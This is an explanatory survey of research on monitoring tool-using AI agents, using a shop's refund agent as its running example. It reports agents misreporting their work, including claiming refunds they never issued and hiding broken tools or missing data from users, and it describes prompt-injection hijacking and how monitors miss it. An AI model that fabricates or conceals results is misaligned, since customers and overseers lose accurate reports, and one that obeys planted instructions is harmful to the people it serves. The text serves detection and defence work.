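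The test used finished runs in which GPT-4o performed AgentDojo tasks under eleven kinds of attack. Of 10,536 usable runs, 2,480 were successful attacks, 7,959 were failed attacks and only 97 contained no attack. Each monitor, also based on GPT-4o, gave every run a score from 0 to 1. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hijacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen other run; 0.5 is no better than guessing. The profile monitor reached 0.949 and a version of AlignmentCheck reached 0.909.

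The ranking changes when the monitors raise actual alarms. At a threshold of 0.5, the profile monitor had slightly higher recall than AlignmentCheck (93.3% against 91.2%) but much lower precision (75.9% against 95.9%). Copty and colleagues do not state false-alarm rates, but their counts work out to about 9% for the profile monitor and 1% for AlignmentCheck. A stricter threshold might help the profile monitor, which they found particularly strong at low false-alarm rates, but a shop would have to find that threshold itself.

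AgentDojo also assumes that the user's request is legitimate, so it cannot test the profile's main purpose. To test that, Copty and colleagues built a separate set of 887 synthetic requests to 35 agents. A classifier sorted them into benign requests, innocent requests outside the agent's role, deliberate attempts to repurpose the agent, and attacks. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 45% when it received the original policies and configuration and 79% when it received the profile. For innocent requests outside the agent's role, F1 rose from 8% to 76%.

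This gain is strikingly large, given that the profile only reorganises information from the original documents. Part of it may come from the set-up, because the model that wrote the profiles had also vetted the test requests. The experiment also classified requests before any agent acted on them, so it is weak evidence about detecting an agent leaving its task during a run.

### A model trained to label every step

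*DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026), which is unrelated to DRIFT, trains a small neural network to find where an attack entered a run and which actions it affected. The network takes a recorded run and classifies both the run as a whole and each step. The four step labels are benign, injection point, hijacked, and failed injection, which means the agent read a planted instruction but resisted it. For the kettle run, correct labels would mark the lookup of order 4417 as the injection point and the work on the other twelve orders as hijacked, so staff would know which refunds to reverse and which text to distrust.

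DriftNet receives each step as text containing the tool, the agent's stated reasoning, the arguments and the result. An existing language encoder turns this text into 768 numbers. Four more numbers record whether the action's arguments contain email addresses or links outside the user's known contacts and domains. A transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) with fewer than two million parameters processes all the steps together, so it can connect a suspicious action with something the agent read earlier.

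DriftNet's training data came from AgentDrift, a set of 12,536 synthetic runs with 71,024 labelled steps. In the final test, on 1,722 runs whose tasks did not occur in training, DriftNet detected 763 of 775 hijacked runs (98.5%) and raised 14 false alarms on the other 947 (1.5%). It raised no false alarms on the 218 runs in which the agent had resisted an attack. It also identified the injection point in 98.7% of hijacked runs. A simple classifier that used surface features, such as suspicious keywords, had a recall of only 57.9%.

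Pinjari and Saint-Germain read all twelve missed runs and found no legible planted instruction at the supposed injection point in nine of them. Those nine misses may be errors in the data rather than in the detector.

Other properties of the data may have made the test too easy. One language model generated every run, and runs with the same fictional user and company tend to belong to the same category. A lookup table that uses only this fictional setting classifies 86.9% of test runs correctly, compared with 55.0% for always guessing the more common class. This can't easily explain how DriftNet finds the right step within a run, but it could inflate its accuracy in classifying whole runs. The runs are also short, at 3 to 11 steps. The manipulated kettle run, with thirteen lookups and thirteen refunds, is more than twice as long as the longest of these.

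### Readings of the model's internal activations

A detector can also read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain review several such methods. TaskTracker measures how the activations change when the model reads outside text, and uses this to detect that the model's task has shifted. Copty and colleagues add that TaskTracker's simple classifiers also worked on kinds of attack they weren't trained on. Another set of probes predicted whether a model had been exposed to a planted instruction, with an AUROC above 0.90 on eight models.

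Exposure alone does not mean the agent has left its task, because agents often ignore what they read. A method called BASIS therefore tries to separate inputs the model would resist from those that would succeed. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also cite a study in which nearly perfect probe results came from incidental features of the test data. They report no recall or false-alarm rate for any of these methods.

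A more immediate limit is that a company whose model runs on a provider's servers normally cannot read the model's activations, so only the provider could use a detector that relies on them. A company that had downloaded the weights could use one itself.

### When manipulated runs are rare

Suppose the shop's agent completes 100,000 runs and outsiders manipulate 100 of them. A monitor with 90% recall detects 90 of the manipulated runs and misses 10. If its false-alarm rate is 1%, it also flags 999 of the other 99,900 runs. Staff receive 1,089 alarms, of which 90 are real, so the precision is about 8%.

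In general, precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F), where π is the share of runs that are manipulated, R is the recall and F is the false-alarm rate. For half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.09%. Even perfect recall would raise precision only to about 9%, so when attacks are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than increasing recall does.

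The next table applies the published rates to the same 100,000 runs. The GPT-4o rows for AlignmentCheck and the profile use rates calculated from Copty and colleagues' counts, and the other AlignmentCheck rows use Abbasi and colleagues' results. Task Shield and DRIFT are left out because their evaluations give neither rate.

| Monitor | Test data | Recall | False-alarm rate | True alarms | False alarms |
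|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignmentCheck, Llama 3.3 70B | AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 90 | 17,300 |
| AlignmentCheck, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 88 | 3,800 |
| AlignmentCheck, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, mainly failed attacks | 91.2% | about 1% | 91 | 1,200 |
| Intent Profile, GPT-4o | AgentDojo, mainly failed attacks | 93.3% | about 9% | 93 | 9,100 |
| MELON, GPT-4o | AgentDojo | not reported | 9.3% | unknown | 9,300 |
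| DriftNet | AgentDrift | 98.5% | 1.5% | 98 | 1,500 |

None of these monitors would reach a precision of 10% if one run in a thousand were manipulated. Their alarms can still be useful, because staff in the worked example would check about 12 alarms to find each manipulated run, compared with about 1,000 runs if they picked runs at random.

Published evaluations tend not to show how many false alarms a detector would raise when attacks are rare. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of detectors that read recorded runs. In test sets that included both normal and abnormal runs, attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the runs, and no evaluation varied that share. They then tested several detectors and calculated their precision at lower attack rates. One was a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, that used the tools in each run and ten general features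 such as the run's length. It had a respectable AUROC of 0.879 on AgentDrift, but with attacks in 2% of runs its precision was 7.6%, or about twelve false alarms for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, its precision was only 0.4%.

Precision also depended on which healthy runs the test included. AgentDrift contains "hard negatives", harmless runs that resemble attacks, such as one in which the agent handles a genuine security warning. At the 2% attack rate, the same classifier had a precision of 11.7% when all the healthy runs were ordinary and 3.9% when all were hard negatives. If the shop really did recall a batch of kettles, its agent would correctly issue many refunds that no customer had requested, and a monitor tuned on ordinary runs could raise hundreds of false alarms in the week of the recall.

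### New tools and a different benchmark

A shop may also add a tool, such as one for tracking parcels, after training its monitor. Abbasi and colleagues simulated this on AgentDrift by hiding a growing share of the tool names from their detectors during the test. The table compares runs with no tool names hidden to runs with all of them hidden. The thresholds came from the training data and stayed fixed.

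| Detector | AUROC, all tools familiar | AUROC, none familiar | False-alarm rate, all familiar | False-alarm rate, none familiar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General features only | 0.830 | 0.830 | 28% | 28% |
| General features and tools used | 0.879 | 0.787 | 19% | 66% |
| Neural network that reads the order of tools | 0.936 | 0.674 | 5% | 74% |

The detector that performed best with familiar tools performed worst with unfamiliar ones. The rankings reversed when roughly half of the tool calls used unfamiliar tools, so a shop could be affected without replacing its whole system. New tasks with familiar tools caused no measurable loss in performance.

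Abbasi and colleagues traced the neural network's failure to the single placeholder it uses to represent every unfamiliar tool. The training runs contained no unfamiliar tools, so the network never learned how to handle the placeholder, which pushed healthy runs towards an alarm. When the researchers randomly hid some tool names during training, the false-alarm rate stayed between 5% and 7% however many tools were new, but the AUROC still fell from 0.943 to 0.794.

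This remedy does not solve the problem of choosing a threshold. Abbasi and colleagues also rebuilt DriftNet's design, whose code was not public. DriftNet reads tool names as ordinary text, so it needs no placeholder. They trained their version on four of AgentDrift's five domains and tested it on the fifth. It still usually ranked hijacked runs above healthy ones (AUROC of at least 0.904), but its scores shifted as a whole. With a threshold meant to give 80% recall, it detected only 34.5% of hijacked banking runs. On web tasks, its false-alarm rate rose to 10.6%, from 0.1% in the original test.

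Changing the benchmark hurt detection more. Every detector that Abbasi and colleagues trained on AgentDrift did no better than chance on AgentDojo, with AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.52. The rebuilt DriftNet fell from 0.998 to 0.481. It reached 0.956 when they trained it on other AgentDojo tasks, so the recordings did contain a signal it could learn.

The detectors had probably learned patterns left by the way researchers made each dataset. In AgentDrift, the text "2026" appears in 74% of benign training runs but only 5% of hijacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five stock phrases appears in 99.6% of hijacked runs and in no benign run. A detector can score almost perfectly on either benchmark by using these patterns, without learning anything about agents that leave their tasks.

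AlignmentCheck had no training on either benchmark and did much better on AgentDojo, with an AUROC of 0.930 using Llama and 0.934 using Claude. This fits the idea that judging whether an action serves the request addresses the detection problem more directly than learning patterns from one set of runs. Abbasi and colleagues caution that their study cannot prove this explanation, and that Meta may have refined the prompt with AgentDojo in mind. They also tested only one pair of benchmarks in one direction, and neither benchmark includes real company traffic.

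AlignmentCheck's alarms were unreliable despite its good ranking. At a 2% attack rate, its precision with Claude was 32.0% on AgentDojo but 5.4% on AgentDrift. With Llama, it was 9.6% and 7.3%, respectively. Because of such differences, Abbasi and colleagues advise security teams to check a detector's threshold on their own traffic before trusting its alarms.

The shop could estimate the monitor's false-alarm rate fairly easily. If manipulation is rare, nearly all of a few hundred past runs will be healthy, so the share that the monitor flags is a good estimate. Recall is much harder to measure. If one run in a thousand is manipulated, staff would have to read about 10,000 runs to find ten examples, and ten would give only a rough estimate.

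## Actions that assume something false about the environment

An action can serve the assigned task and still be impossible. Suppose a customer complains about a cracked kettle without giving an order number, and the shop's agent requests a refund on order 4471, which does not exist. The customer did want a refund, so a monitor that only tests whether actions serve the request might allow it. A single lookup in the order database would expose the mistake. Ordinary code can catch many false assumptions like this one before the agent acts.

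### What an action takes for granted

Opening a file presupposes that the file exists, and calling a tool presupposes that the tool is available. Shan, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *StateMirror*, use such conditions to define a hallucinated tool call:

H(a, s) = { p ∈ φ(a) : ψ(p, s) = false }

Here a is the proposed action and s is the state of the environment just before it runs. φ(a) is the set of conditions the action assumes, and ψ(p, s) is the result of checking condition p in state s. H(a, s) is the set of assumed conditions that are false, and the action is hallucinated if this set is not empty. For example, running the script reproduce.py in the folder /repo assumes that both the folder and the script exist. If only the folder exists, H contains one condition and the action is hallucinated.

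The refund on order 4471 makes at least four assumptions.

| Assumed condition | How the shop could check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The refund tool exists and takes an order number and an amount | Compare the call with the tool's description | True |
| Order 4471 exists | Look it up | False |
| The agent may refund $38 | Compare the amount with the $50 cap | True |
| The kettle arrived cracked | Ask for a photo and have somebody look at it | Unknown |

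The definition does not depend on why the agent made the assumption. *MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, judges an action by the information the agent had, and counts it as hallucinated if it is unfaithful to the task instructions, the history of the run, or what the agent currently observes.

A hallucinated action can be defined as one that assumes something false about the environment, or as one that conflicts with what is in the agent's prompt, including its own history. The two definitions usually agree, but not always. Suppose an agent looks up an order, an employee deletes the order a minute later, and the agent then requests a refund for it. The request assumes something false, although it fits everything in the prompt. If the agent instead looks up the same order five times, it ignores its own history, but every lookup is valid. Code can apply the first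 definition without interpreting the agent's reasoning. The second also catches mistakes that assume nothing false about the environment, but a person or another model has to judge what the agent should have understood.

### Invented tools and assumed permissions

Agents sometimes call tools that do not exist. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark for tool-using agents, calls these "ghost tools" and cites bug reports from real software projects. The name often belongs to a tool in a related software library. A harness has a list of the real tools, so it can reject an unknown name with certainty. Checking whether the agent picked the right tool from the list is harder.

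Tool names affect both kinds of error. In *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that four recent strong models chose a wrong or unavailable tool in 3.9% to 8.6% of cases. When they replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under a different name, the error rates rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%. Models seem biased towards particular tool names. In a related test, six models tended to produce the same name repeatedly even with no tool list in the prompt, and errors rose sharply when that name conflicted with the real list. Renaming a shop's refund tool could therefore increase hallucinated calls even if the model stays the same.

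Qi and colleagues also tested five published methods for reducing these errors. All five helped with the original tool definitions, but none lowered the average error rate across six versions of the tools. The researchers' own method, EscapeGuard, directs the model's attention to the current tool descriptions. With Llama 3.1 8B, it cut the error rate after a name change from 50.4% to 8.6%. But EscapeGuard needs access to the model's internal computations, which customers of a hosted model normally don't have.

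An agent can also assume a permission that nobody gave it. In *HALLPERM*, Alam, Ahad and colleagues gave 16 models tools whose descriptions left out some parameters that the server would accept, such as one for deleting files, and then requested tasks that seemed to need those parameters. The models used a risky undocumented parameter in only six of 768 cases (0.78%), but in 65.95% of cases the accompanying text claimed or implied a privilege that the agent did not have. In one case, a user asked for code to run outside its sandbox, which limits what the code can reach. Llama 3.1 8B made an ordinary call, which the server would have run inside the sandbox, but stated that the code would run outside it.

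The 65.95% figure is a poor guide to everyday use because many of the requests asked for extra privileges outright, and one of the two system prompts told the models to attempt such tasks anyway. To find unsafe claims, the researchers searched for phrases such as "outside the sandbox", which some requests already contained, and had GPT-4o-mini judge the matches. Still, the sandbox example shows how a call with valid parameters can rest on a false belief about permissions. The six undocumented calls differ in that the server would have accepted them, so a check that only tested whether the parameters worked would have approved them.

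### Ignoring what the prompt contains

To test whether agents act on the evidence in front of them, Zhang and colleagues collected runs from six simulated environments and froze each one just before a likely mistake. Different models then received the same prompt and chose the next action. In one case, an agent had to message two employees about their passwords. It tried to switch from Mike's conversation to Mark's, but the switch failed and the screen still showed Mike's conversation. The agent continued as if the switch had worked and sent Mark's information to Mike.

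In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an LLM judge classed between 29.0% and 44.2% of actions as hallucinated, depending on the model. The models that completed the test included GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. Impossible goals, such as filling in a field that did not exist, caused many hallucinations, while pop-up messages caused almost none. The test used moments chosen because mistakes were likely, so these rates do not apply to ordinary runs. The models are also from 2025 or earlier, and the judge agreed with human labels in only about 76% of a 160-case sample.

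### Hallucinated calls in 4,398 coding runs

Coding agents make it easier to measure hallucinated actions in ordinary work, because researchers can rebuild a software project as it was before each action. Shan and colleagues started with 80,036 public runs of SWE-agent, an open-source agent that fixes bugs in Python projects. They kept at most one failed and one successful run per bug, which left 4,398 runs with 120,801 tool calls. Automatic rules flagged calls that caused certain errors or that the harness rejected. Two researchers then examined each flagged call in its original context, and a third settled disagreements.

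They confirmed 9,595 hallucinated calls, about 8% of the total.

| | Failed runs | Resolved runs |
|---|---|---|
| Runs studied | 3,560 | 838 |
| Runs with at least one hallucinated call | 46.6% | 32.3% |
| Hallucinated calls per affected run | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| Share of all calls that were hallucinated | 8.2% | 6.2% |

These figures don't establish that hallucinated calls made the runs fail. Failed runs averaged about 30 calls and resolved runs about 16, so failed runs had more opportunities for a mistake. The difference in hallucinations per call is much smaller. Nearly a third of resolved runs also contained a hallucinated call, so one such call is weak evidence that a run will fail.

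Most of the false assumptions were simple. Missing files and wrong paths accounted for 43.3% of the hallucinated calls, and missing Python modules or symbols (the functions and classes inside a module) for 41.9%. Another 14.7% misused a tool or the code editor. For example, an agent tried to search lines 100 to 1,200 of a file with a tool that treated "100" as the file name. Four calls fell outside these groups.

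Hallucinated calls wasted steps and tokens even when the agent recovered. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 episodes, each starting with a hallucinated call that had an identifiable target. In 1,120 of them, the agent eventually made the intended call correctly, after a median of three steps and 22,400 tokens. In the other 486 (30.3%), it never did, and it continued for a median of 18 more steps before failing the task.

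The 8% figure probably understates the problem in these runs, because the search began with errors and so missed calls that made a false assumption but caused no error. But the collection dates from 2024, and newer agents may make fewer such mistakes. When the researchers later ran SWE-agent with Qwen3.8, their detector found hallucinations it could act on in 79 of 475 runs (17%), though it misses some.

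### Checking an action before it runs

The detector, also called StateMirror, sits between the model and the environment and checks each tool call in four steps.

1. It converts the call into a standard form. If the call would run a Python script, the detector also reads the script.
2. It extracts the conditions the call assumes, such as "this file exists" or "this module contains this symbol". It leaves out any condition that it cannot work out without running the code.
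3. It checks the remaining conditions against the project's files, the installed packages and the tool descriptions. These checks only read data, so they change nothing. If a check is inconclusive, the condition passes.
4. If a condition is false, the detector warns the agent which one, before the call runs. It can also block the call and have the agent propose another.

In one run, an agent working on a bug in the web framework Django tried to run a test script that relied on a package called repro_app. The package did not exist, so StateMirror blocked the call. The agent then created the missing definitions and fixed the bug.

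StateMirror is a deterministic check that uses no language model. Shan and colleagues tested it on 2,508 actions, 1,401 of them hallucinated, from the failed runs of four coding agents. They compared it with three LLM judges and a crude baseline that flagged every action from which StateMirror could extract a condition, without checking whether the condition was true. The false-alarm rates below are calculated from their counts and are per action, not per run.

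| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StateMirror | 94.0% | 72.2% | 0.817 | 5.8% |
| Crude baseline | 57.9% | 97.9% | 0.728 | 89.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 69.4% | 53.5% | 0.604 | 29.8% |
| Codex 5.6 Sol | 64.0% | 54.2% | 0.587 | 38.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 77.1% | 44.5% | 0.565 | 16.7% |

The baseline beats every LLM judge on F1, although it flags nine out of ten valid actions, because 56% of the test actions were hallucinated. A detector that flagged everything would score 0.717. Precision and the false-alarm rate are more informative, and StateMirror is clearly better than the judges on both. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the judges, which received a summary of each project while StateMirror could inspect the project itself. A judge that could look up files might do better, but it would probably remain slow. StateMirror took a median of 1.5 milliseconds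 per action, while the judges took 14.5 to 17.7 seconds.

Hallucinated calls are much rarer in practice than in this test. If they made up 8% of calls and the false-alarm rate stayed at 5.8%, StateMirror's precision would fall to about 52%. It did far better in live runs on 385 bug-fixing tasks, where it checked 3,829 actions and warned about 50, of which 46 failed as soon as they ran. The difference is probably because most live actions are plainly valid, whereas an automatic search had wrongly flagged every valid action in the test set as a failure.

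Agents can usually act on the warnings. In a controlled test with 100 hallucinated calls, they replaced 95 with calls that avoided the problem. When StateMirror blocked calls in live runs, the first replacement worked in 45 of 46 cases.

To measure the overall benefit, Shan and colleagues replayed the 79 Qwen3.8 runs with warnings up to the faulty call, then let the agent continue with StateMirror's blocking switched on. Average time fell by 15.8% and token use by 11.8%, but the agent fixed the bug in 48 of the 79 runs with or without blocking. Blocking could matter more when an error has lasting effects, such as an email to the wrong person, but the study did not test such cases.

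### Does training for reasoning make this worse?

Many current models learn to write out their reasoning before they act. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) investigated whether this training makes them more likely to invent tools. Its test was built from 296 tools and used requests that required a specific tool. In one version the model had no tools, and in the other it had only an irrelevant one, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response was always to admit that the necessary tool was missing. An LLM judge counted a hallucination if the model invented a tool, used the irrelevant one or made up an answer.

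The main experiment used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, to train two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on tool tasks with the same data and rewards. One version had to reason before each tool call, and the other called tools directly.

| Model | Hallucination rate, no tools | Hallucination rate, irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
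| Trained to call tools directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason first | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

Training the model only on school mathematics problems also increased hallucinations, so the cause cannot simply be too much practice with tools. The effect also appeared in larger models. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, hallucinated in 17.6% of cases with no tools, compared with 10.8% for its counterpart DeepSeek-V3. For two versions of Kimi K2, the rates were 4.4% with reasoning and 1.0% without.

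Yin and colleagues conclude that the increase is most closely associated with reasoning. The evidence for that is weaker than the evidence for the increase. The version that reasoned first also improved much more on ordinary tool tasks, so it may have invented tools more often because it had learned a stronger habit of using tools. The finished models being compared, such as the two from DeepSeek, differ in many aspects of training besides reasoning.

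Telling the reasoning version to use only the tools provided hardly helped, and it still hallucinated in 87.5% of cases where it had no tools. Further training on examples of honest refusals reduced that rate to 55.8%, but the score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

Later work has mostly examined related questions without repeating the training experiments. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, accepts the result and attributes it to mathematics training that rewards correct numbers but not declining to answer, so a model learns to always produce an answer. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports a compatible effect. When training rewarded only the final outcome, Qwen2.5-7B went from 2.2 to 6.8 rounds of tool calls per task. However, those tools were real, so this is evidence only of overuse.

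Other studies separate the effect of training from the effect of how much a finished model reasons. *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucinations in reasoning models than in others, but giving a model more room to reason did not increase them. In *HalluWorld* (2026), GPT-5.5 hallucinated in 4.8% of cases both with reasoning switched off and at the highest setting, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% to 8.1%. Neither test involved tool calls, but both suggest that switching off reasoning in a released agent might do little to reduce hallucinations.

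Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, urge more caution about the general claim. They examined 58 sources for evidence that a single change, with everything else held constant, had improved a model's reasoning while making it less factually reliable. None met their standard. This finding does not refute *The Reasoning Trap*, because they assessed factual reliability and not invented tools. They also stress that the absence of such proof doesn't rule out harm.

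Some newer models recognise when a tool is missing. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 reported that they lacked the tool they needed, but Gemini 3 Flash made no tool calls and invented a complete result, including stock figures and a submission number. One case does not show how common either response is, but it suggests that the problem varies between current models.

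### Actions that pass every check

StateMirror missed 390 of the 1,401 hallucinated actions in its main test. In 288 of these, it failed to extract the relevant condition from the code or command, so it never checked the false assumption. Recall was lower, at 53.2%, for hallucinated calls from successful runs. Many of those calls depended on temporary files or on values that existed only while the program was running. A shop's refund tool would be simpler to check than arbitrary Python code, but someone would still have to list the conditions for each tool.

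Even a complete list would not catch an action that is valid but wrong. If order 4471 exists but belongs to another customer, the refund will go through. The shop could add a check that the order belongs to the person who wrote in, but this would catch only one kind of mix-up. If the customer has two kettle orders, the agent could still refund the wrong one.

Mistakes of this kind can do more damage than calls to the wrong tool. *More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that agents often noticed when they had chosen the wrong tool and switched to another, and their success rate fell by less than 8%. When a parameter was wrong, they tended to trust the result and continue, and in most cases their success rate fell by more than 12%. A manipulated agent's actions can pass every check, as the twelve refunds prompted by the planted delivery note would have.

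The environment can also return false information. *AgentRobustBench* includes tools that return old data as if it were current, and others that report success without changing anything. A check that relied on the same data would not catch the agent's mistake.

Some of the conditions that justify an action are not recorded in any database. Before a refund, code can confirm that the order exists and has not already been refunded, but those records don't show whether the kettle was cracked or whether the customer would accept a replacement. An LLM judge could assess a photo or an email, but it would sometimes be wrong. A check on proposed calls also misses cases where the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way without calling the refund tool.

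## Reports of actions that never happened

When a tool call fails, the harness normally returns an error, which the agent and any monitor can react to. A fabricated report causes no error because the agent never made the call. Suppose the shop's agent reads the email about the cracked kettle, looks up order 4417, and replies that it has refunded $38. The trajectory contains a successful lookup and a successful message, but no refund call. The order number and price are correct, and the reply looks normal. The customer has no reason to complain until the money doesn't arrive.

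Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs by eight model families, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In the airline and retail tasks, agents closed with a confident claim of success in almost half of the failed runs, which is about a tenth of all runs. (This count requires only a failed task and a confident closing message, so some of these agents may have acted, but wrongly.)

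LLM judges were poor at detecting false claims of success. Advani tried five judge models with several prompts, and none exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification. The judges treated confident language as evidence of completion, so they rated a false claim of success as more complete than an admission of failure. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached 0.83. If staff reviewed the 10% of runs it scored as most suspicious, they would catch 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge. But half of the flagged runs would be false alarms, and the classifier's AUROC fell to about 0.67 when it was transferred between airline and retail tasks.

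### Checking the answer against the trajectory

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) compared agents' answers with the record of each run. It re-scored 33,583 runs by 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The original scoring had compared each answer with a reference text that described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") but did not contain the correct answer, so it could not show whether a reported temperature came from the tool.

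Gurram replaced this scoring with a validator written in ordinary code. It uses the request to determine which calls the agent should have made and what those calls should have returned, then checks four components. The table shows how they apply to the kettle case.

| Component | What has to hold | Refund reported but never issued |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every required call | Fails, because no refund call ran |
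| Parameters | The calls ran with the right arguments | Holds for the lookup, but there is no refund call to check |
| State | The run made exactly the changes the task required | Fails, because the payment records are unchanged |
| Answer | The answer contains the required values, the correct tool results support them, and any claimed change took place | Fails, because the reply claims a refund |

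A run counts as correct only if all four components hold, though the state check applies only to tasks that change something. For runs whose step logs were lost, the validator could check only the answer.

Three people also labelled a sample of runs, using the descriptive reference texts. The validator disagreed with their majority on 18 of 85 runs. Gurram compared these 18 with the correct tool results and found that the validator was right in 16 and the majority in none. The other two were ambiguous. In eight of the 18, the majority had accepted a plausible answer from an agent that had not executed any tool.

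The scoring method could change a model's result substantially. On the same 306 runs, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when the test only checked for words from the reference text, and 5.6% with the validator. Gurram developed the validator's rules while inspecting some of the same data, which is a weakness. However, changing 20 of the validator's settings one at a time never altered the ranking of the models.

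### A harness that accepted answers too early

Gurram counted a run as fabricated if the agent got no tool output but still claimed a result or action that required a tool. The fabrication rate ranged from 0% to 42.5%, depending on the model.

| Model | Runs with a tool call | Runs with a fabricated report |
|---|---|---|
| Hermes 3 Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% | 38.5% |
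| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 59.5% | 18.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 61.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.0% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 0.0% |

These are lower bounds, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that an LLM judge flagged.

Much of the problem came from the harness. It let a model write an action and a final answer in the same response, but gave priority to the final answer and ended the run before the action could execute. Of 469 runs in which a proprietary model made no tool call, 462 had this pattern. The shop's agent would fail in the same way if its model wrote a refund request together with a reply announcing the refund, and the harness sent the reply but discarded the request.

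How often a model calls tools can depend heavily on the interface. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs with this harness and in 93.5% with native function calling, where the model issues calls in a dedicated format. Gurram suggests using native function calling, making the model stop after it writes an action, or rejecting any final answer that follows an unexecuted action. The shop could do any of these without changing the model's weights, and they would remove the cause of many fabricated reports.

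The simulated tools seem to matter less. In a separate pilot, four OpenAI models fabricated results in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real ones. This difference is within the 10-percentage-point margin that Gurram had set in advance.

The tested models date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates apply only to this harness. *ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested 19 mostly newer models with native tool calling, on tasks where the tool returned a value they were unlikely to guess. In tasks that required the tool, the models called it and then added invented data only 0.13% to 2.42% of the time, and skipped it about 12% to 29% of the time. Soni's categories don't distinguish skipped calls where the model invented a result from those where it answered honestly, so the low fabrication rates may leave out some cases that Gurram would count.

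### One wrong argument and a cheap monitor

An agent can also call a tool and then report a lookup it never made. Gurram tested this with 1,085 pairs of runs by seven models. Both runs in a pair used the same model and task, but in one of them software changed an argument in the first tool call before it executed. The new value was valid but wrong, so an agent that asked for London's weather might receive Manchester's. The agent could still notice the problem and repeat the call.

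The change raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run executed at least one call and no calls failed validation, the rate rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Gurram selected these pairs by what happened after the change, so the larger increase is descriptive and not a clean causal estimate. In 286 pairs, the agent was right without the change and wrong with it. In 157 of these, it never repeated the call with the correct argument, and in most of those it also reported values that the correct call would not have returned.

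A panel of three LLM judges barely detected this effect. Their error rate was 67.2% without the change and 69.7% with it, an increase small enough to be chance. The judges could compare answers only with the task descriptions, and they rejected most answers in both groups. The word-matching test even showed a small improvement, because an answer with the wrong city's weather still contained words from the reference text.

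Fabrication can also make a model look robust in such a test. Gemini 2.0 Flash's error rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points, but the model executed no tool in 165 of its 175 altered runs. A wrong argument can't affect a call that never executes, and nearly all its answers were wrong anyway.

Gurram also tested a monitor that takes only about seven microseconds per run. It withholds the answer after a second tool error or if the answer contains a number that appears in no tool result. With GPT-4o mini, it reduced the share of tasks answered wrongly from 55.8% to 32.8%. However, it withheld a third of all answers, and withholding the same number at random would have reduced the share to 37.1%.

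Even this small advantage disappeared when Gurram applied the validator. The monitor withheld answers on 186 tasks. An unmonitored run had answered 100 of these wrongly, but a random choice of 186 tasks would have included about 130 wrong answers. Variation between the two runs explains part of this result, but there is no evidence that the monitor picked out wrong answers. The monitor also couldn't detect the fabricated reports above, because a run without a tool call has no tool results to compare with the answer.

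### Tools that fail without an error

An agent may call a tool correctly and receive nothing usable. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested this with requests for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only a tool could supply. Every tool result was unusable. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded dishonestly in 14.1% of cases, by giving an unsupported value or inventing a reason for withholding one.

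Nearly all of these cases depended on how the tool reported the problem. The dishonesty rate was 0% when the result was marked as an error and 45.3% when it was marked "ok" but the value was blacked out. Sethi and colleagues also examined the standard prompts of nine agent frameworks and found that none included instructions for handling a tool failure.

Requiring the model to write a line before each answer stating whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED cut the dishonesty rate to 0.87%. A monitor can also read this line easily, and over 99% of responses marked FAILED were honest. But every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so the study does not show how often a model would wrongly declare a failure when the tool had worked.

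### Agents that hide a failure from the user

Agents sometimes give dishonest reports even after a clear error message. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that they could not complete as requested. It defines "agentic upward deception" as a final report that makes the task look more successful than the trajectory does, or Φ(report, goal) > Φ(trajectory, goal), where Φ is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The kettle reply meets this definition because the report indicates success and the trajectory does not.

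| Obstacle | What the agent concealed | Average rate | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file-reading tool is broken | That it could not read the file | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the necessary information | That the information was missing | 76.4% | 55.0–90.0% |
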